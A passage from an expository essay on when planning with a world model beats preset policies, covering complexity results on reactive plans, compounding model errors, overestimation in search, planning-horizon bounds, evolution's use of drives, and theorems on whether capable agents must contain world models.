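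By the end, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that quick, approximate responses are fine for walking or for a video game, and that an agent can prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies. He objected that such an agent cannot do better by thinking for longer. Chapman admitted that Pengi, a more ambitious program he had built with Philip Agre, could not recognize some kinds of novel situation, and that many tasks require plans. He thought coupling a planner to a reactive system would combine the worst features of both, but hybrids such as AlphaGo have since shown that this was too pessimistic.

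### Paying in memory or in time

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described universal plans as stores of ready-made reactions that use more memory to save time. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) formalized this trade-off. It called a universal plan small if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and fast if the time needed to choose each action does too. It proved that for some planning problems no universal plan can at once be small, be fast and reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, does not collapse to one of its lower levels, as most complexity theorists believe.

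The proof turns 3SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a planning problem. 3SAT asks whether $n$ true-or-false variables can take values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. In the planning problem, one set of actions assigns the values, another ticks off conditions that those values satisfy, and the goal is to tick off every condition. Any solution takes at most $8n^3 + 2n$ actions. If a small, fast universal plan existed, one could follow it for that many steps and check whether it reached the goal, which would solve 3SAT with far less computation than the assumption allows. This holds however the universal plan was obtained, so even unlimited selection beforehand could not produce a small, fast one.

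Dropping either requirement removes the difficulty. A huge decision tree with the right action for every state is fast, and a planning program that works out the first step of a shortest plan each time is small. But Jonsson and Backstrom count any method of computing the next action as a universal plan, including a planner, so the theorem does not favour planners in general. On these problems, a small planner has to be slow. The tree needs memory for every state that could arise, while the planner needs time only for the states that do. A planner is therefore the better choice when only a few of many possible states occur and there is time to plan.

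Many problems are easier than this. In the ten rooms, a route-finding program is both small and fast. Sometimes planning once is enough. Geffner's *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* describes a task where a program must move a marker onto a green block without knowing where the block is. A planner produced a small controller that moves the marker along the table, going up and down each tower it meets until it finds the green block. The planner worked on a single arrangement, but the controller solves the task for any number and arrangement of blocks.

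### Simple worlds with complicated policies

None of this establishes how often a simple world requires a complicated policy. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a case where the gap is extreme. The state of their world is a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

$$f(s,0) = 2s \bmod 1, \qquad f(s,1) = (2s + 2^{-H}) \bmod 1.$$

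Here $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces. In binary, each action drops the first digit of $s$ and shifts the others one place to the left. Action 1 also flips the digit that ends up in place $H$ (ignoring carries). The reward is approximately the first digit, so the aim is to bring as many ones as possible to the front.

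Take $H = 4$ and $s = 0.01100$ in binary. The fifth digit is 0, so the agent should choose action 1, which produces 0.1101. The new 1 in the fourth place brings a reward three steps later. In general, the best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit $H+1$ is 0. That digit alternates between 0 and 1 as $s$ increases, so the policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 32 for $H = 4$ and more than two million for $H = 20$.

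Approximation helps little, because any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward still needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$. A neural network with a fixed number of layers therefore cannot represent such a policy unless its width also grows exponentially. A planner needs only the simple dynamics to look ahead. If it looks $k$ steps ahead and uses a value function to evaluate the final state, that function needs only about $1/2^k$ as many pieces. But if the planner tries every action sequence, it has $2^k$ times as many to compare, so it again saves memory by using more time.

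A policy's complexity also depends on the machine that stores it. "Check digit $H+1$" is a very short rule for a machine that can read binary digits. Dong and colleagues note that a network with about $H$ layers could represent the value function compactly, but they found such networks hard to train even in a toy environment.

To see whether the gap appears without careful construction, they generated 1,000 random worlds with dynamics of at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of these worlds. When they made the dynamics fluctuate more, it had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7%. They then trained a standard model-free learner on one world whose best policy has 765 pieces. Even with 16,384 hidden units and a million practice runs, it did not get close to the best reward, whereas planning three steps ahead with learned dynamics did. They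 attribute the failure to the network's limited expressive power. For the policy, that cannot be the whole explanation, because a network of that width can form more than 16,000 pieces. But this learner stores values, and the exact value function has about 40,000 pieces.

The difference between values and policies matters even more in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023), which shows that the effects of actions can be much simpler to compute than the values of states. In its simplest example, the state is a row of $n$ zeros and ones, each action flips two of them, and the reward comes when all are zero. A small circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute what any action does. The agent can reach the reward only if the number of ones is even, so anything that computes the value of a state also computes whether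 that number is even. To do this, a circuit with a fixed number of layers must grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. The paper proves the same kind of gap for a broader family of worlds, in which the agent steps through the positions of a row and may flip each digit on the way to a target pattern.

A preset policy can handle these examples easily, however. In the first, it only has to flip the first two ones it finds, and it can do anything when the number is odd. In the second, if nothing restricts when a flip works, it can flip any digit that differs from the target and otherwise move on. Neither rule needs a world model or a value function. The theorems are therefore a much bigger problem for systems that store exact values than for systems that store responses. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a ranking consistent with this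 conclusion, in which the model of the world is simplest to represent, the best policy is next and the best value function is hardest.

A preset policy can also beat planning. Dong and colleagues mention worlds where much of what happens is very hard to predict but doesn't affect the reward. A beaver that had to predict every eddy in the river before repairing its dam would do worse than one that followed the sound of running water. A planner can avoid this problem only if its world model leaves out such irrelevant details.

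For more realistic tasks, the evidence comes mainly from simulated robots. In five such environments, Zhu and colleagues found that small networks of the same size fitted the dynamics and rewards much more accurately than the values. Dong and colleagues found that adding four steps of planning to trained systems helped a simulated humanoid considerably and simpler bodies very little. They also looked for a realistic environment whose best value function was too complex for a sufficiently large network, but did not find one. In the other environments they tried in this search, including one where a robot hand turns a cube, planning reduced the experience the system needed but no longer improved performance once the model-free learner had trained for long enough.

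## Planning with a model learned from little data

Several of the planners above started with a correct world model. The player of the hash game knew the function, and the animal that could find a route through any arrangement of doors had an accurate map of them. A reader of the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues objected that search generalises well only if the system can accurately determine its options, the consequences of each, and how valuable those consequences would be. The reader thought it very unclear whether a system that had to learn to do this for itself would do it well enough.

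An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch can be wrong about its options, their consequences or their value. If it doesn't realise that it could shake the branch itself, it has missed an option. If it climbs out and the branch breaks, it was wrong about a consequence. If the fruit is poisonous, it was wrong about the value.

The reader's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its programmers gave it the legal moves, the result of each move and the conditions for winning, so its search works even in positions nobody has played. The programs that played the video games Dota and StarCraft at the time had no such simulator and did not use AlphaZero's approach. DeepMind's MuZero has since learned its own model of Go and chess and planned with it, but it needed an enormous amount of practice. The reader expected the best player at any given level of computing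 power to be a trained network with a small search on top, but had doubts about planners that are not given the rules, a group that includes every animal.

### Errors that compound

If a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 60% chance of predicting 10 steps in a row correctly and an 8% chance of predicting 50. To have a 60% chance of predicting all 50 steps correctly, it would need 99% accuracy on each step.

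A model's errors are seldom independent. If an animal's map is wrong about one door, every route through that door fails but all the others work, so a 50-step plan that avoids the door may be sound. But one error can also cause others. After its first mistake, the model bases its next prediction on a wrongly predicted situation, which may be unlike anything it learned from.

A planner can limit the effect of prediction errors by replanning after every step from where it has ended up. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that does this in simulated control tasks. Its predictions don't have to be exact 20 steps ahead, but its choice of the next step still depends on predictions up to its planning horizon. With the trained models held fixed, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Compared with the system's usual horizon of six steps, a horizon of 20 made planning take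 3.2 to 4.6 times as long and, on three of the tasks, reduced reward by between 8.8% and 85.8%.

The planning horizon can vary from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes a method that learns how much error builds up around each state and looks less far ahead where there is more of it. In its experiments, the method learned considerably more efficiently than the model-based and model-free systems it was compared with. An animal using this method would plan further ahead in rooms it walks through every day than in a corridor it has seen once.

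The model that predicts single steps best does not always produce the best long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of a world model on a navigation task, and the version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at reaching distant goals. The paper suggests that this version made the differences between actions look sharper, so the planner chose nearly the largest movements available. However, the versions also differed in how much of the recent past they took into account, and testing three versions on one task cannot show which difference was responsible.

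### Search favours overestimates

A planner takes the option that looks best, and an option can look best because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more options the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates.

Suppose an animal knows that its usual route is worth exactly 5 points. It also considers some untried routes that are each worth 3, but its estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each untried route has about a 2% chance of looking better than the usual one. The chance that at least one of them does is 21% with 10 untried routes and 90% with 100. If the animal takes the route that looks best, it averages 4.6 points when it considers 10 untried routes and 3.2 when it considers 100. The more thorough search does worse even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

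An animal that learns by trial and error has a similar problem, because it also picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. But it acts on its estimates one step at a time and corrects them as it goes, whereas a planner can build a long plan around an overestimate many steps away. The planner could reduce this risk by lowering its estimates for options it knows little about. If it took 2 points off every untried route, it would almost never leave its usual one by mistake. But it would also usually ignore an untried route worth 6, so this protection makes planning less useful in new situations.

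Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, observed the same effect in whole plans. They generated small random worlds, tried every action in every state between 2 and 20 times, built a model from the results, and planned in it with different horizons. A longer horizon always helped when they scored the plans inside the model, but when they scored the same plans in the original worlds, it helped at first and then made things worse. The planner was overfitting, meaning it adapted its plans to accidents in the data.

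### Data from the wrong places

More data reduce both problems, but only if the data concern the part of the world that matters. Suppose an animal has walked from A through B to E a thousand times. Those walks are perfectly consistent with a map that shows the door between C and D open and with one that shows it shut. Another thousand walks along the same route would not help the animal choose between the maps. But if someone shuts the door between B and E, the animal's best action depends on which map is right. A world model can therefore predict past experience very accurately and still be useless in a new situation.

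A planner has to assume something about actions it has never observed. When an action was missing from the data, Jiang and colleagues had the model predict a reward of 0.5, the middle of the range, and treat every next state as equally likely. This guess is reasonable in a random world but would be a bad one for an animal on thin ice, so natural selection may have to provide a better default, such as caution near water.

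### How far ahead to look

Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on how much a planner can lose by using a model learned from data. The bound applies to a world with a set $S$ of states and a set $A$ of actions, in which each step brings a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma_{\text{eval}}^{\,t}$ of its full value, where the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is slightly below 1. The planner may use a lower factor $\gamma$, which gives distant rewards less weight and results in a horizon of roughly $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The planner is given the rewards but estimates the effects of actions from $n$ observations of each action in each state. It then follows the policy that would be best if its estimates were correct.

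The loss is how far this policy falls short of the best possible one, measured from the starting state where the difference is largest. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}.$$

The term before the plus sign limits the loss from being short-sighted. It simplifies to $(H_{\text{eval}}-H)R_{\max}$, where $H_{\text{eval}} = 1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ is the true horizon, so each step the planner cuts from its horizon adds at most $R_{\max}$ to the loss. The term is zero if the planner uses the true horizon, however bad its model is.

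The term after the plus sign bounds the loss from errors in the model. It contains $H^2$ because a longer horizon makes a wrong prediction more serious and gives errors more steps to accumulate. It shrinks with the square root of $n$, so four times as many observations halve it. The logarithm grows with the number of states and actions, with the confidence required, and with $|\Pi_\gamma|$, the number of policies that are best under some possible set of effects.

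This last number connects the horizon with overfitting. A planner that maximizes only the next reward doesn't need to know what its actions lead to, so only one policy can be best unless there are ties. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies become candidates, and none drops out. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are eventually at least 256 candidates among the 1,024 possible policies. Some of them will look good by accident, as with the animal's hundred untried routes.

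To see how the best horizon depends on the data, treat the square root as a fixed number $L$ and measure the loss in units of $R_{\max}$. The bound becomes

$$H_{\text{eval}} - H + 2H^2L,$$

which is smallest when $H = 1/(4L)$. Since $L$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, an animal with a quarter of the data should look about half as far ahead.

The bound is much too loose for choosing a planning horizon. With 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 observations of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the bound is lowest when the planner looks about three steps ahead. But if the true horizon is 100 steps, the bound on the loss is still 98.5, and the largest possible loss is 100. The bound also applies only if the planner has tried every action in every state $n$ times, so it does not cover a room that the animal has never entered.

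The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of this size, with a true horizon of 100 steps, and let the planner learn from 5 to 50 random walks of ten steps each. In almost every world, the best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps.

Short-sighted planning loses unusually little in these worlds, because every action moves the agent at random to one of five of the ten states. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that even with an accurate model, the loss from looking less far ahead depends on how rewards and transitions are arranged. In the five rooms, the food is four moves from B when the door is shut. An animal whose data justify a horizon of only three steps would not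 find the food by planning from B, unless it also had a value function that gave D a high value.

Limited computation has a similar effect to limited data. Jiang and colleagues gave a planner an accurate model of a problem too large to search completely, and let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences of actions before each move. An intermediate planning depth worked best in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of sequences.

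A planner can also estimate a suitable horizon from its own experience. It builds a model from some of its data, makes plans with different horizons, and tests them on a model built from the rest. In the random worlds, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. But both models come from the same experience, so the test cannot reveal problems in places the planner has not been.

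### What a weak model does to the advantage of search

The toy model of bits assumed that a bit of search is worth as much as a bit of selection. Suppose a poor world model reduces the worth of a bit of search to a fraction $r$ of that. Search then contributes $rx$ instead of $x$, and the best amount of search is where $f'(x) = rN$. With $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 10x^2$ as before, and $N = 200$ kinds of situation, the results are as follows.

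| Worth of a bit of search ($r$) | Best $x$ | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5.2 | 5 |

The advantage falls with the square of $r$, because search that achieves less is also less worth building, so most of the advantage disappears when $r$ is 0.2. If the search machinery also takes a fixed 100 bits to produce, the total with search drops to 4.7 and the preset policy does better.

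A poor model may still be worth having in a very varied world. With 2,000 kinds of situation and $r$ still at 0.2, search gives a total of 2 bits, compared with 0.5. But a model adequate for 200 kinds of situation may not be as good for 2,000. If $r$ is inversely proportional to the number of kinds, search adds the same 4% however varied the world becomes.

Another comment on the 2019 paper objected that the number of bits needed to build a search procedure varies between environments, because efficient search requires knowledge of the problem. The longest path through a network, for example, is hard to find in general but easy to find if the connections are one-way and never form a loop. Hubinger and colleagues agreed that the number varies, but expected environments to differ mainly in how much search they require. The objection could matter a good deal, because if selection had to supply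 four bits of knowledge for each of the 200 kinds of situation, search would reach only about 4.5 bits in total, even with $r = 1$. Selection would not have to supply this knowledge if the planner could learn it during its own life from the few observations it gets.

### Getting more from the same data

There is also a good argument that planners need less data than other learners. An animal that plans can improve its map on any walk, even one that does not lead to food, and can join parts of different walks into a route it has never taken.

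Some of this benefit does not require a world model. A learner can store its experiences and learn from them repeatedly, a method called *experience replay*. After finding food at the end of a long walk, it can replay the walk until every step has a higher value. The stored experiences are a perfect record of what the learner has observed, so a learned model improves on them only if it correctly predicts something the learner has not observed. Value functions generalise too, and it isn't obvious that models should generalise better.

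*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) compares two learners on a set of possible worlds in which chance plays no part and the rewards are known. The first learner rules out every world that contradicts the moves it has observed and keeps the value functions of the remaining worlds. The second only checks that a value function makes the value of each observed move equal its reward plus the discounted value of the state it led to. The paper proves that the first learner never has more value functions left than the second, and sometimes has fewer. If the set includes every possible way that moves could lead to states, both learners have exactly the same ones left.

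For example, suppose the red doors in a building are either all open or all shut. An animal walks through a red door between two rooms that are equally far from the food by other routes. A learner that checks only values learns nothing about the red doors from this. A shut door would have left the animal in a room just as good as the one beyond, so the values for both kinds of building pass the check. An animal that reasons about doors learns that all the red ones are open, including one on a shortcut at the other end of the building. If the doors were unrelated, it would learn nothing about the shortcut either.

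Young and colleagues also tested whether ordinary neural networks behave like this. Their agents had to reach the top left corner of a three-by-three maze. All the agents had data on every possible move in mazes with one wall, and varying amounts of data on mazes with two walls, where they were tested. One agent learned values directly from the data. Two others learned a model and then learned values from moves simulated with it, one using single moves and the other using sequences of ten. An agent failed if, in any cell of the maze, most of its 30 training runs led to the wrong choice.

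| Data from the two-wall mazes | Values from data | Model, one step | Model, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moves along the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moves from the farthest cell | fails | fails | succeeds |
| None | fails | fails | fails |

When the data covered only the path to the goal, the agent without a model had never seen the alternatives to the correct moves in the two-wall mazes. It wrongly treated moves that were better in the one-wall mazes as still better. The models had learned that the result of a move depends on whether there is a wall in the cell ahead, which also holds with two walls.

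None of these agents planned in the narrow sense, because they used their models only to practise and then acted on stored values. The experiment therefore supports the premise that knowledge of consequences carries over better than stored values, but not the value of planning itself. Planning should help in the case shown in the bottom row of the table, where the agents with models failed because they imagined moves only from states in their data. Young and colleagues point out that an agent could instead use its model to work out a response when it meets the new maze.

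Young and colleagues found that learned models also helped in larger problems where the agent gathered its own data, but they chose these problems to suit models. Each problem had little randomness and was made of simple parts that could combine in many ways. The agent also occasionally reached a reward by luck, which let the model learn where rewards were. They argue that such luck is realistic, since someone might gather edible plants for a long time before working out how to grow them.

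Jiang's random worlds and Young's mazes give opposite impressions of what a planner can do with little data, mainly because they differ in how many separate facts the planner has to learn. A table of what every action does in the small maze would have 11,520 lines, one for each combination of the 256 possible wall arrangements, nine cells and five actions. The rule about the cell ahead depends only on the agent's position, its action and whether a wall is in the way. That makes at most 90 cases, and the one-wall mazes cover all the ones that matter. In a random world, every action in every state has its own effects, so the planner learns nothing about one case by observing another.

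A planner can plan well from few observations if a small number of facts determine what its actions do, it has observed those facts, and they still hold in the new situation. If two neighbouring walls made the floor between them collapse, a model trained only on single walls would confidently predict a safe crossing, and the planner would fall through.

Being able to learn a model from little data does not help if learning what to do is even easier. Young and colleagues note that a learner that already has the correct value function gains nothing from a model and may do worse by using one. Evolution sometimes gives animals something close to a correct value function, most clearly where the goal is reproduction.

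### Fitness as the hard case

Natural selection favours whatever increases an individual's *inclusive fitness*, which is roughly how many copies of its genes it passes on, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives to have theirs. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that evolution supplied drives and biases, rather than a planner that pursues fitness directly, because one lifetime provides too little evidence about what increases fitness.

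Suppose a taste for some food raises the average number of surviving offspring by 1%, from 2 to 2.02, and that the numbers otherwise vary by chance. Detecting this difference with reasonable confidence would require comparing roughly 40,000 individuals with the taste and 40,000 without it. An individual can observe only its own life and those of a few neighbours, and it may not learn how many of its offspring survived until it is too old to have more.

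A lineage goes through many more trials. If one individual in a thousand starts with the taste, and chance does not eliminate it early on, half the population will have it after about 700 generations, without any animal having to discover what the taste is good for. In a population of 10,000, those generations amount to about seven million lives.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* reaches a similar conclusion but gives more weight to other reasons. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and biologists understood many of its causes, such as returning favours, only in recent decades. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent trying to maximise fitness without this knowledge would have failed badly. Early brains were also limited to pursuing short-term rewards. An animal that ate sugary food in autumn because it liked the taste might store fat,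 survive the winter, mate in spring and have offspring in summer, even though it could not have foreseen all this.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that evolution could in principle have given animals the knowledge directly. An animal born knowing that fatty food usually helps it reproduce could stop eating it after learning that it no longer did. But rewards had guided brains for millions of years before any brain could reason generally about consequences, and evolution, as Dennett also argued, adds to old designs more easily than it replaces them. So people came to plan for the rewards they already had. This part of the argument is about what evolution can build, so it would hold even if a single life provided plenty of evidence.

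A planner's drives work like the value function at the end of a short search. An animal that can look only ten minutes ahead can still act in ways that benefit next summer's offspring, because its taste for apples reflects how eating them affected its ancestors' reproduction. The animal doesn't have to learn those distant consequences itself, so it can use its few observations to learn things that need little data, such as how to reach the fruit. This works as long as the link between apples and offspring stays the same. If the link breaks, planning still makes the animal better at getting apples, but getting them no longer helps it have offspring.

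### Planning to get better data

In *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), Kokotajlo and Kumar call planning "self-correcting". They accept that it can fail because the model is inaccurate, the options are too few or the planner uses its time badly, but they argue that a planner can notice these problems and plan to fix them. It can collect data, improve its methods or acquire resources, so that its future self is better placed to reach the goal. In their example, someone walking through a building looks up from a phone, sees where the door handle is, and can then plan how to grasp it.

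The example makes the reply look stronger than it is, because looking up takes only a moment and is safe. Suppose an animal gets 5 points a day from its usual route. An unexplored route has a one in five chance of being worth 10 points a day and is otherwise worth nothing. On the day it explores, the animal gets 2 points on average instead of 5, so it loses 3. If the new route is good, the animal gains 5 extra points on every later day, so the average gain is 1 point per later day. Exploring is worthwhile if the animal expects to use the result for more than three later days.

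If finding out whether the route is good takes ten days, the average loss is 30 points, and the result has to stay useful for more than thirty days. In a building where the doors change every month, the animal should keep to its usual route. Each exploration might improve its map, but the map would be out of date before the improvement made up for the lost points.

Acquiring resources, which Kokotajlo and Kumar also recommend, helps when the planner can recover from a failed exploration. An animal with a store of food can survive several bad days that would kill a hungrier one, but the food doesn't help if failure kills even a well-fed animal. If the unexplored route kills the animal whenever it is not worth 10 points, exploring gives an average of 2 points for each day the animal would otherwise have lived, against 5 for staying on the usual route. The longer the animal would have lived,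 the more it loses on average by exploring. The planner might learn about the danger safely by watching others, but then somebody else has to take the risk. A lineage can survive fatal experiments because the relatives of the animals that die live on.

Planning to get better data also relies on the model that needs correcting. An animal that wrongly believes a door is open may plan a route through it and discover the mistake, but one that wrongly believes the door is shut will never go there, so it won't find out. A planner is therefore more likely to correct mistakes that make an option look too good than mistakes that make it look too bad, unless it deliberately checks things it thinks it knows.

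Fitness is an extreme case of slow exploration, since a single observation can take a lifetime. People eventually worked out what increases it, but they needed written records and the work of many generations. Even then, most of them still wanted what they had wanted before. Kokotajlo and Kumar count protecting one's present goals as one way to plan better.

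## Theorems on whether selected systems must contain a world model

The arguments so far start with a planner and assess how well it performs, but we can also start with a system that performs well and work out what it must contain. If no system could perform well without a world model, any process that successfully selected for performance would have to produce world models, and part of the discovery claim would hold regardless of how evolution or training produced them. Several theorems seem to show that good performance requires a world model, but they depend on demanding definitions of good performance, and some use a weak definition of a model.

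### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) asked whether controlling a system requires making a model of it. They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently for survival must learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the 1970 paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate what it shows.

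In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state $s$, a regulator takes an action $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the outcome that is more common overall lowers the entropy of the outcomes. For example, two equally common outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 60–40 split has 0.97 bits. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy, so it never mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state. It may mix actions with the same outcome, but this serves no purpose, and the simplest optimal regulator takes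 only one action in each state. Its action is then a function of the state, $r = h(s)$, which is all Conant and Ashby mean when they call the regulator a model of the system.

The definition counts some odd things as models. Suppose the state is the arrangement of doors in the five rooms, and the outcome is whether the animal eats. An animal that never leaves room A goes hungry every day, so its outcomes have zero entropy and it is an optimal regulator. Its action is a constant function of the doors, so it also counts as a model of them.

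In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, calls the title and summary of the original good regulator paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. The proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so the regulator doesn't need to infer it. Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator only sensor readings and having it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it used the readings to work out how likely each state is and chose its action from those probabilities alone. But another regulator could make the same choices without working out the probabilities.

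### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth's main repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some information, keeps part of it, and only later learns which task it faces.

Suppose an animal sees signs one evening of how likely it is that a door with food behind it will be open the next day. In the morning it learns what it could eat at home. The food behind the door is worth 1, the food at home is worth $y$, and the animal has time for only one. It should try the door if the probability that the door is open is greater than $y$. If $y$ is always 0.3, the animal needs to remember only whether the probability was above 0.3. If $y$ can be anything between 0 and 1, it has to remember the probability itself, because for any two different probabilities, the best choices differ when $y$ is between them.

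The general proof works in the same way. Let $x$ be the early information, $M(x)$ what the regulator keeps of it, and $P(S \mid x)$ the probabilities of the system's states given $x$. If two pieces of information lead to different probabilities, and some later task has a different best action under each, an optimal regulator must store them differently. If they lead to the same probabilities, a regulator that stores as little as possible must store them identically. Therefore

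$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x').$$

The regulator's memory can now be called a model, but the result requires perfect decisions, a sufficiently varied set of later tasks and no wasted memory. An animal with spare memory could store the signs it saw instead of building a model. The model describes the system's current state, so it lets the animal predict the effects of its own actions only if "state" includes the rules that determine those effects.

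A reader of Wentworth's essay concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models. This goes further than the theorem, which covers what the regulator's memory holds but not how the regulator uses it to choose an action. The regulator could look up the action in a table, using the stored probability and the value of $y$.

### Doing well after any change

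*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) is about agents that still do well after the world has changed, so its theorem is closely related to the argument from novel situations.

A *causal Bayesian network* represents the world. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent may observe some of the variables. It makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A *shift* sets a variable to some value or alters its value by a rule that ignores the other variables. Shifts can also be random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise afterwards. Its *regret*, written $\delta$, is the best possible expected utility minus the agent's own.

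If the agent has zero regret after every such shift, an observer who knows the utility function can use the agent's decisions to work out the whole network of variables that influence utility. This holds for almost all worlds, except some with finely tuned probabilities. If the regret is at most $\delta$, the observer recovers each probability with an error of at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero when $\delta$ is zero and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. The recovered network may then be missing weak causal links.

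The proof finds points at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose an animal chooses between a long route worth 4 points and a short route worth 10 if a door opens and nothing if it jams. It must choose before it sees the weather or the door. An observer wants to know the probability $p$ that rain jams the door. When it is certain to rain, the animal takes the long route, which shows only that $p$ is at least 0.6. The observer then tries mixtures in which it rains with probability $q$ and otherwise someone props the door open. Suppose the animal switches from the short route to the long one at $q = 2/3$. The routes must be equally good at that point, so

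$$\tfrac{2}{3}(6 - 10p) + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 = 0,$$

where each term is the short route's average advantage in that kind of weather or with the door propped open, weighted by its probability. The solution is $p = 0.9$. If the observer repeats this in dry weather and gets a different probability, rain must affect the door. The full proof continues backwards in this way, from the variables that affect utility directly to their causes.

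This makes precise the point of the earlier example, in which an animal saw wind shake fruit from a branch. An agent needs to know what causes what to do well however its environment changes. This need also makes limited data a more serious problem. If an agent's observations fit two causal diagrams equally well, and the diagrams call for different decisions after some shift, no method of learning can guarantee good decisions after every shift, whether or not the agent plans.

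However, the standard of performance is extremely high, because the agent has to cope with every shift to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer shifts would reveal only part of the network. They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility, which excludes an animal that changes its position by walking. They expect the theorems to hold without this assumption but don't prove it.

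### Achieving any goal in a fixed world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions change the state of the world. The world's rules stay fixed while the goals vary. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with some probability $p$. A world model is any approximation of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

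A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and in the next step turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The theorem is that its policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ of each probability $p$, with

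$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that handles goals of depth 501 with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.033. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, where the agent's chance of success may be as low as a tenth of the best possible, the error is at most 0.1.

To extract the model, an observer gives the agent goals that make it bet on how often something will happen. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent meets its goal if it steps left and then gets through on at most $k$ of ten pushes, or if it steps right and then gets through on more than $k$. Its first step shows which outcome it is betting on. When $k$ is 6, the chance of getting through at most six times is 35%, so a competent agent steps right. When $k$ is 7, the chance of getting through at most seven times is 62%, so it steps left. The switch at 7 out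 of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent that only has to achieve half the best possible chance could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, but more pushes would narrow the estimate.

The theorem holds only for goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is concerned only with the next state, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of any one transition probability.

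The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience, using goals built from up to 10 repetitions. It fell to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, using goals with 200 or more repetitions. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model, not that agents built without one acquire one.

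Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to simulate the environments AI agents work in, cites their theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models.

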